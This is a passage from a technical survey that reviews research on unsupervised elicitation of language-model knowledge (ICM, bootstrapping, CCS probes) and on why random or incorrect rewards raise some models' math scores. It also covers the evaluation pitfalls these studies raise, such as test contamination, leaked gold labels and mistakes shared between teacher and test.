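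Suppose we have four claims to label. Two answer "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" with 14 and 20, and two answer "What is 10 − 2 × 3?" with 4 and 24. The table uses invented probabilities to score four ways of labelling them. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Claims marked true | Probability of each label given the others | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score at *α* = 1 | Score at *α* = 50 |
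|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 4 | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 | −44.6 |
| 20 and 24 | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | −138.6 |
| 14 and 20 | 0.4 | −3.67 | 2 | −5.67 | −185.3 |
| All four | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 | −25.1 |

At *α* = 1 the correct labels score highest. The second row is also free of contradictions, because 20 and 24 are the answers you get by ignoring the order of operations and working from left to right. It scores lower only because that pattern is harder for the model to predict. If this mistake had been common enough in the pretraining text, the wrong labels would have scored highest.

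At *α* = 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with, marking everything true scores highest. A label that never changes is easy to predict, and the penalty of 4 is too small to outweigh that advantage. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

### The search

Four claims have only 16 possible sets of labels, but 2,000 claims have 2²⁰⁰⁰, far too many to try. ICM therefore builds up a good set step by step:

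1. Choose a few examples, usually eight, and label them at random.
2. Draw another example, favouring those with a logical link to examples that already have labels. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by *d*, keep it with probability exp(−*d*/*T*).
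5. Return to step 2.

The number *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search accepts a drop of 5 points 61% of the time at first, but only about 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search avoid getting stuck.

Suppose the random start in the example marks 20 as true. The search then draws 14, which the model also labels true. The repair step compares the consistent options and keeps 14, which removes the bad initial label. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. But starting with random labels for every example often trapped the search in a poor solution.

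### Accuracy against gold labels and human annotators

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for the first task below and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other two. Each task had between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a word problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 (gold) |
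| TruthfulQA: is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 (gold) |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (one human annotation per example) |

The first two comparisons are strict, since only the labels differ. ICM's deficit of 1.1 points on TruthfulQA is 11 answers out of 1,000. With the smaller Llama model, ICM fell further behind gold labels on this task, as we would expect if ICM can only bring out what a model has already learned.

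On Alpaca, ICM beat noisy human labels, not gold labels. Each training example had a single annotation, while the test labels were majority votes among four people. ICM's lead was about 23 of 933 test comparisons.

Human labels did much worse at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, a task that people find hard. The annotators got 60% of the test examples right, while ICM and gold labels both reached about 80%.

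Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with gold labels that they had flipped at random until both sets were equally accurate. Prompts containing ICM's labels always worked better. This looks like the reverse of the weak-to-strong experiments, in which student models overcame random errors but copied a weaker model's mistakes. The difference is probably that the model already tends to make the same errors as ICM, so it loses little by learning from them. Random flips contradict things the model already gets right, and because a prompt holds a limited number of examples, those contradictions are unlikely to cancel out.

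ICM fails when nothing in the model leads it to the intended concept. In one test, the "better" poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance because nothing in the base model connects a poem's quality with the sun, whereas gold labels would reveal the rule.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements. On Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced judgements about everyday behaviour, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with all four models tested. Fine-tuning on them matched or beat fine-tuning on human labels. ICM was weakest at comparing how pleasant two outcomes are, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama improved only from 52% to 60%. The comparison with human labels isn't strict, because the paper describes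 the human-label baseline as fine-tuning chat models, while ICM started from base models.

Another test measured whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 identities. ICM's failure rate was 4.1%, compared with about 12% for the base models. But a labeller that marked every statement true would have no failures, and ICM's score tends to favour the shortcut of giving every statement the same label. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with moral judgement.

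### Claude models in the gold labels and as judges

Wen and colleagues produced the GSM8K gold labels partly by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the steps of each solution with those in the dataset's own solution. Any mistakes Claude made went into both the training and test labels. A model trained on gold labels can learn these mistakes and get credit for them, whereas the ICM-trained Llama benefits only if it happens to share them. This may slightly favour the gold baseline, and it means the test doesn't measure correctness alone.

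The evaluation of a chatbot depends even more on related models. Claude 3 Haiku used ICM to label about 6,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained a final reward model on the result. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels from Anthropic's production data.

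They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons between the two. The judge was the reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same company and model family, so it may have shared some of the preferences that ICM drew out of Claude 3 Haiku. A revised experiment has the same weakness, because it used an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and a Claude 4 Opus reward model as the judge.

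Both assistants fell well short of the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the assistant trained on human labels.

### Why labels that fit together might be true

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the supervision comes from pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole set when it predicts the answers one after another. A coherent set needs few bits to describe, and the theory favours it for the same reason statisticians often prefer simple explanations.

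In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% put mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries, split evenly among the four combinations. Choosing a popular sauce for each food separately might give mustard and ketchup, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair. Mayonnaise on both is more common, at 30%, even though mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food.

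ICM's score is slightly different because it predicts each answer from all the others. In this example, mayonnaise on one food makes mayonnaise on the other certain, so the pair would get a perfect score even if only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both. Mutual predictability is high when answers predict one another, even if the whole pattern is rare. This helps explain why labelling everything true can score so well.

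Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If a set of answers takes *b* bits to describe and we have *N* gold labels to check it against, then with probability 1 − *δ* its accuracy on those labels differs from its true accuracy by at most

√((2*b* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*)

For *b* = 100 and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is about 32 points with 1,000 gold labels and 10 points with 10,000. The guarantee is tightest when the model's predictions closely match the process that generates the true answers, and the paper argues that a pretrained model is the best practical choice for achieving this. ICM uses no gold labels, and for that case the paper offers only a conjecture. The theory also can't help when pretraining has made a falsehood easier to predict than the truth.

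### Random labels and simple bootstrapping

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) examined which parts of ICM matter. It measured how much each method closed the performance gap between a model given no training or examples and one given the same procedure with gold labels.

Their simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and labels half of them true and half false at random. This tells the model nothing about which answers are right, but it does show the format and the kind of judgement required. (Rewards that contain no information about correctness can also raise a model's scores in reinforcement learning.)

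The second method is bootstrapping with consistency. The model labels some examples without help, and a program removes contradictions by keeping the most confident prediction for each question. The remaining labels go into the prompt for the next batch, and the process repeats. Two rounds were enough, and more added at most a point or two.

| Method | Gap recovered with labels in the prompt | Gap recovered with fine-tuning |
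|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

(For the first row, fine-tuning used the predictions that the model made from prompts with random labels, not the random labels themselves.)

On Alpaca, the model scored within a point of its gold-label result when its prompt contained just one example with a random label. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with gold ones. Consistency was also effective by itself. Fine-tuning the model on its own unaided answers, with contradictions removed, nearly matched gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

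Most of ICM's apparent success therefore doesn't require searching for mutually predictable labels. Bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label comes from a prompt containing earlier ones. In the forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored the follow-up work became more sceptical that the mutual predictability part of the score matters, and another who had tried to replicate ICM also found that consistency mattered much more.

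Wen and colleagues' own version of ICM for large datasets is also close to bootstrapping. It divides the examples into groups, fine-tunes a model on all but one group, uses that model to relabel the remaining group, and resolves contradictions by keeping the most confident prediction.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended with a space, which made Llama more likely to continue with a number than a word. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with random labels. On the blog posts, the model reached about 75% without examples, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues weren't sure why the figures differed, but the higher baseline left ICM much less room to show an improvement.

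### Gold labels in the consistency rule

The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a rule for this dataset under which two different answers to a question can't both be correct. But Shrivastava and colleagues report that the experiments used a rule that depends on the gold labels. It requires answers with the same gold label to get the same predicted label, and answers with different gold labels to get different ones.

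One question in the dataset is which city is the biggest in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The answers offered are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are wrong. Under the rule, the model must label these four answers either all true or all false. If it can identify London as a capital, it can then reject Saint Petersburg as well, even if it would otherwise have accepted it.

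This leak could explain part of the 90.9% score, but probably not all of it, because TruthfulQA results got only moderately worse when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule to allow a comparison, so their bootstrapping results on TruthfulQA have the same advantage.

### A rerun of the official code

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the published ICM code, using settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. As with majority-vote training, stopping at the peak would have required some gold labels.

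Other researchers told them of similar problems. But one of Wen's co-authors had reproduced the original findings with a different codebase and base model, and Alizadeh and colleagues obtained good labels on moral questions. The method can work, but it may be fragile.

The search is also slow, because each time it considers a change, it has to recalculate the probability of every label collected so far. Labelling *n* examples therefore takes at least about *n*²/2 runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. The rerun took hours for 256 examples on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

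### More training data

Training sets of about 2,000 examples may be too small to show what gold labels can do. Shrivastava and colleagues increased them to about 30,000 for GSM8K and Alpaca, and fine-tuning on gold labels gained around 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases they either didn't improve or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help.

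They suggest that a short training run mainly elicits what the model can already do, whereas a long run on gold labels also teaches it something new. A model's own labels can't easily supply information that it lacks. If so, the model's own labels matched gold labels at 2,000 examples because gold labels added little in a short run, not because the two are equally informative.

The experiment did not include ICM itself at the larger size, so we don't know whether it would have fallen behind. Wen and colleagues' results with Claude are mixed. In their first version, with almost 400,000 examples, the reward model that relied on ICM beat the one trained on human labels. In the revised version, with 5,000 examples, ICM was slightly better than human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, Claude 4 Sonnet reached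 66% with human labels, while most of the other reward models were near chance.

ICM has a practical advantage when human labels are scarce. Claude 4 Sonnet did 6% better with 5,000 examples labelled by ICM than with 512 labelled by people, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did 15.2% better. But the ICM training set was about ten times larger, so these results don't show that ICM's labels are better than human ones.

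### Features more noticeable than truth

The truth is fairly easy to find in all these datasets because no other feature is comparably salient to the model. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues added competing features in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, several other probes, and prompts whose labels came from bootstrapping, which they used instead of ICM because it produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

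In one experiment, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt included a statement that a professor favoured one of the two answers, which the researchers had picked at random. This appeal to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people, lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The drop in accuracy thus depends on how prominent a feature is to the model.

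A more natural test used a collection of political statements, with a prompt asking whether each was factually correct. Most methods gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Only combinations of many probes avoided this. On online comments, nearly all the methods except bootstrapped prompting labelled toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

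Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed dealing with distracting features by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately before training a probe. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the professor problem, it made no appreciable difference.

They also trained probes by combining the CCS loss on the harder questions with gold labels on easy ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. The labelled examples could in principle steer a probe away from the wrong feature. This and other combinations sometimes helped, but none worked reliably on every dataset.

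### Unbalanced data and questions without a true answer

CCS should have trouble when nearly all the training claims are correct. Almost every statement ending in "Yes" is then true and almost every one ending in "No" is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. On GSM8K, CCS got much worse when every training solution was correct. The same argument applies when every solution is wrong, but CCS surprisingly worked as well as usual or better in that case.

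A more realistic test was to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. This matters because someone looking for rare misconduct will usually have few or no examples of it. A probe trained on the easy number comparisons scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

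Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no true or false answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

which is 0.5 when a method treats both kinds of claim alike and approaches 1 when it is confident only about mathematics. Every unsupervised method stayed below 0.6. CCS learned partly to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting, as Canavan and colleagues explain in a shorter account, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

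### Methods left out of the stress tests

The stress tests cover prompts and probes but no methods that fine-tune the model, such as weak-to-strong training or ICM, so the evidence about ICM is indirect. ICM's similarity to bootstrapped prompting gives some reason to expect the same failures.

ICM's score can also favour false labels. Suppose that, in the experiment with the professor, the model can predict each label with probability 0.8 when the labels follow the truth and 0.95 when they follow the professor. Over 100 examples, the log probabilities sum to −22.3 and −5.1 respectively. Both sets can be free of contradictions, since the professor always favours exactly one answer, so ICM would select the professor's labels. Mutual predictability rules out arbitrary labels, which answers part of Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS, but it can't rule out a false pattern that the model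 can predict more easily than the truth.

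## Random and wrong rewards that still raise scores

In the follow-up work on ICM, prompts with random labels recovered much of the gap to gold labels. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, random rewards raise some models' test scores almost as much as rewards based on an answer key. A model can therefore improve under a new indirect signal for reasons that have little to do with the signal's accuracy.

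### Five rewards compared

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems using five reward rules. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The table shows how many percentage points it gained in 300 steps with each rule.

| Reward | An attempt earns 1 if | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
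| Incorrect | its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The incorrect reward still contains some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong majority answers are close to the right one, and that an attempt is rewarded only if it reaches a definite answer. This run also used fewer questions, because it was limited to those the majority got wrong. The random reward contains no such information. Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) prove that if nothing else in training uses the answer key, replacing the key with a different one would not change the probability of any course of training.

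Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its question. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, a coin toss rewards about six of the right ones and penalises the other six, so the pushes towards and away from right answers cancel on average. The fact that most rewarded attempts are correct therefore doesn't explain why random rewards raise scores.

Most of these gains disappeared with other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with gold rewards. With random, incorrect and format rewards, the Llama and OLMo models usually improved little or not at all, and some got worse.

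A full explanation has to cover both what improved in the Qwen models and why a random reward would improve it. Explanations based on habits, prompts and memorised answers address the first question, while those based on clipping and entropy address the second.

### A habit of reasoning in code

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it made up the output. Even so, its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

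Shao and colleagues also encouraged the habit directly by making the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. This helps explain why the gains depend on the model, since strengthening a habit raises scores only if the habit makes that model more accurate.

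The increase in code use can't explain the whole gain. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracy, the shift to 95.6% code use would have raised the total to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%. That is a gain of about 10 points, less than half of what the random reward achieved. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without code, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. They mention less repetition as another habit that training can easily bring out.

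### Starting scores that were too low

Training may also raise a model's score by making up for a badly chosen prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. The untrained model would then score about 69%, compared with about 71% after training with random rewards.

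Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar problem with the chat template, the standard wrapping that marks a user's message. The base model had not learned to use this template, and its accuracy dropped sharply with it. Much of its apparent improvement during training only restored the accuracy it already had without the template. The Qwen version already trained to follow instructions had learned to use the template, and it gained little from the same training.

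Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures or standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had considerably understated the starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. Likely causes of the understated scores include unsuitable sampling settings, tight limits on answer length, and programs that failed to recognise correct answers.

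If the proper starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is about 69%, the gain from the gold reward also shrinks, from 29 points to about 10. This correction is rough, because a better prompt might raise the trained models' scores too.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

Qwen2.5's original training data may also have included the test problems. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model produced the rest word for word.

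| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but to only 2.0% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data.

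Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On AIME 2024, the random and incorrect rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the gold reward. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the non-gold rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the exact differences are uncertain.

To test the idea on problems that no model could have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The answers were often long decimals, which the model almost never got exactly right, so the gold reward gave partial credit:

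reward = 1 − ½ × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − ½ × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the true one. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer of 10.5 instead of 10 earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.025 = 0.725.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, but these faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model.

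Wu and colleagues conclude that memorised problems, not mathematical strength, explain the gains on MATH-500. But besides being new to the model, long-decimal arithmetic is much harder for it to get exactly right than contest mathematics, and the model's usual habits may be less useful for it.

### Looking for memorised answers inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for direct evidence of memorization. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became worse at both.

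They then studied the questions that Qwen had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which they treated as leaked. On leaked MATH-500 questions, the original model scored 78% and the trained model scored 98%. Restoring the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 lowered the trained model's score to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points gained. Accuracy on LiveMathBench problems did not change.

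This suggests that a specific part of the network matters for the contaminated test. But the model need not have memorised a question to go from getting it wrong to getting it right, since it may have started using code or finishing its answers. The original model's 78% also suggests that chance or the prompt caused many of its earlier failures.

In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues trained a detector for signs of memorisation and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever the detector responded. It responded to 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, and weakening the neurons made 19 answers wrong again. It never responded on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. At least some of the gains therefore seem to depend on memorised answers. The other 109 answers stayed correct, but weakening a few neurons may not block a memory stored in many places.

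### Clipping, entropy and model strength

Something in training must still make the model use its memorised answers and good habits more often. Shao and colleagues' main candidate is clipping, a limit the training algorithm places on updates. The algorithm usually updates the model several times from one batch of attempts. If a token's probability has risen by more than 20% since the model wrote those attempts, a reward no longer raises it further, but a penalty can still lower it.

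The limit is 1.2 times a token's probability before the update. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.02, while a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Random rewards and penalties would otherwise cancel out on average, but the limit holds back rare choices more than common ones, so training strengthens what the model already tends to do.

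When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and code did not become more common. However, two of the methods made only an eighth as many updates, and the third made training erratic, with some runs reaching high scores. In their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation for the gains from random rewards and add that these gains need not reflect improved ability.

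*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the experiment and found almost the reverse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and by the paper's calculation, the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

The ratio is weaker evidence than it appears. The ordinary pushes under random rewards mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. Corrections that all pointed the same way would match that total after 17² = 289 updates. The training runs are better evidence against clipping, but runs vary so much that a few of each kind can't settle the question.

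Chen and colleagues also tested whether lower entropy explains the gains. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It fell during training with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. The gains therefore don't require lower entropy. Lower entropy also doesn't guarantee gains, because a model can become more certain of wrong answers.

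They propose that random rewards do less damage to models that already answer most training questions correctly. If *c* of *G* attempts are right, the push towards correct answers that a random reward loses, compared with a gold reward, averages

*c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*

With 16 attempts, this is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. As this account predicts, a strong Llama model trained on another model's reasoning improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not.

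But the same formula also gives the whole push towards correct answers that a gold reward would supply, so a random reward loses all of that push on average. This helps explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they get better.

The two studies disagree most directly about memorisation. Yan and colleagues attribute the MATH-500 gains mainly to memorised answers. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain the gains, because the Llama model improved and the possibly contaminated small Qwen model didn't. The Llama result is weak evidence, since Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the model's base version and its teacher. The small Qwen result does show that contamination isn't always enough to raise scores. The studies also concentrated on different signals, with Yan and colleagues studying incorrect rewards and Chen and colleagues random ones.

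### Gains on newly generated problems

Mao and colleagues (October 2026) provide the best evidence that random rewards can work without memorised answers. They generated new school-style arithmetic word problems and used them to train copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. The copy saved at the end of the main pretraining stage solved 2.5% of the problems. Training it with gold rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 percentage points on average, while random rewards raised it by 4.3.

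Shortly afterwards, in a stage that used more high-quality and task-focused text, the model started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of the eight runs reached 59.0% to 77.5% and account for most of that gain. Across the 12 checkpoints from this stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw little improvement in the finished OLMo models, though they also used harder problems.

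Mao and colleagues then trained the two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many of the rewarded answers are correct, so it can't explain why two models trained on the same answers gain different amounts.

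In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The random tokens gave the model no question to solve or remember, so the successful runs must have changed how it approaches mathematics problems in general. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing the next word.

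The prompts matter in other experiments too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that, in a small artificial task, random rewards on a broad mix of prompts raised entropy and destroyed the model's abilities.

No single explanation covers all these results. Contamination probably inflated the MATH-500 gains, and better prompts can reproduce much of them, but neither explains the gains on new problems, whose cause is still unclear. Gupta and Joshi also consider the question open, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

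### Subtracting the random gain

Random rewards provide a useful comparison, whatever the cause of their gains. Suppose a random reward raises a model's score by 20 points, a new indirect signal raises it by 25 and a gold reward raises it by 28. Because the model can gain 20 points without any information about the answers, at most 5 points of the new signal's gain can be credited to its content, compared with 8 for gold. Without the random-reward comparison, the new signal would appear to deliver 89% of the gold gain.

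In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training with correct labels raised scores by 7.7 points more than training with random rewards. Majority voting raised them by 5.7 points more, and the incorrect reward by 2.7 points more, even though every label it used was wrong. The gain over random rewards therefore does not measure the effect of correct information alone. Some of it may come from encouraging complete answers, or from the choice of questions.

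The subtraction also assumes that the gains are additive, which they may not be. An informative reward might bring out the same good habits without the random drift or clipping that produced them in the random run. Then its content could account for more than 5 points. Two good signals can also look similar because both models are close to the highest score they can reach.

Chance makes the estimate even less precise. On a 500-question test, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, and a 5-point difference is only 25 questions. Differences between training runs can be far larger, as half of Mao and colleagues' runs showed. Random rewards also took longer to raise scores than the other rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so someone comparing a new signal with a random reward after 50 steps could credit the new signal with a gain that the random reward would have matched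 by step 300.

If random rewards harm a model, subtracting their effect from a new signal's effect can give a number larger than the signal's total gain. For example, if random rewards lower the score by 6 points and the new signal raises it by 2, the difference is 8 points, but much of that may only be avoided damage. This is easier to see when the results also include the untrained model and a format-only run.

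### Controls for a new signal

A study of a new training signal needs a random-reward run with the same questions, number of steps and algorithm as the main experiment. It should repeat this run several times and report the average, because picking the run with the highest test score uses the test answers to select a lucky run.

A test of a training signal also needs models from several families. Shao and colleagues tried TTRL's majority-vote training on ten models and found that it worked consistently for Qwen but often failed elsewhere, which shows how misleading a test on one family can be. The method may still work outside Qwen, since Shao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each model, and Zuo and colleagues had reported clear gains for a Llama model.

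The test problems should be newer than the model's training data, or newly generated. They should also be suitably difficult, since a signal may fail on new problems only because they are too hard. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic and Mao and colleagues' word problems were both new, yet gave different results. An easy way to check whether a model has seen an older test is to ask it to complete truncated problems, though it may know a problem without being able to recite it.

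Researchers should measure the starting score as carefully as the final one. They should test the original model with and without the chat template, with a few solved examples, with the recommended sampling settings and with enough room to finish its answers. Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual test answers, so that others can check whether training improved the model's mathematics or only its formatting.

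## Mistakes shared by teacher, student and test

Random-reward controls and new test problems don't help if the test's answers contain the teacher's own mistakes. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 10% of the items in a yes-or-no task. A student that copies it exactly is 90% accurate but scores 100% on a test the teacher labelled. Suppose another student is 97% accurate and is right wherever the teacher is wrong. It disagrees with the teacher on that 10% of items and on the 3% it gets wrong, so it scores 87%.

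More generally, let the teacher be wrong on a share *t* of the items, the student on a share *e*, and both on a share *s*. On the teacher's labels, the student gets

score = 1 − *t* − *e* + 2*s*

Two mistakes cause two disagreements if they are on different items, but none if they are on the same item. The table compares this with a test whose labels are also 90% correct but whose errors are random. All figures are percentages.

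| Student | True accuracy | Score on the teacher's labels | Score on labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher | 90 | 100 | 82 |
| Never wrong where the teacher is | 97 | 87 | 87.6 |
| Wrong only where the teacher is | 97 | 93 | 87.6 |
| Never wrong | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Random errors in the test labels lower the students' scores but leave their ranking correct. If the labels instead contain the teacher's errors, a student that copies the teacher ranks above one that makes no mistakes, and a larger test would only confirm this ranking.

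The same calculation applies when the gold labels contain the teacher's mistakes. This can happen when the teacher learned from labels made by the same faulty process as the test labels, as with ImageNet, or when a model helped write the answer key, as in one of the ICM experiments.

### A test set kept away from the teacher

To avoid this problem, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) did not use their teacher to label the test set in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. The teacher, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama Guard 3, sorted about 97,000 prompts into safe or one of seven categories of harm. The test used 6,361 other prompts, with labels from the public datasets that supplied them. If the teacher had labelled the test too, it would have scored 100% by definition, and nobody could have measured how far the students fell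 short of it.

On the independent labels, the teacher caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts, and a student one sixteenth its size caught 70.8%. The student wrongly flagged 23 of 600 harmless prompts and the teacher 29, a difference too small to rank them.

The test was not fully independent of the teacher, however. The researchers compared several candidate teachers on this test and picked the best, so that teacher's score may be slightly too high. They also converted each dataset's categories into their own seven without checking the results against human judgement. Mistakes in this conversion could favour the student, though the researchers argue that they would affect every model alike. The teacher's labels also went through a conversion table, so if the test labels contain the same mistakes, a student can learn them from the teacher and get credit for them, while a model trained on other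 data can't.

The teacher and its students also did badly on the same categories, including harmful advice and non-violent crime. The researchers suspect that the category definitions are at fault. But students that copied a weak teacher would also do badly on the same categories, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### How often models make the same mistakes

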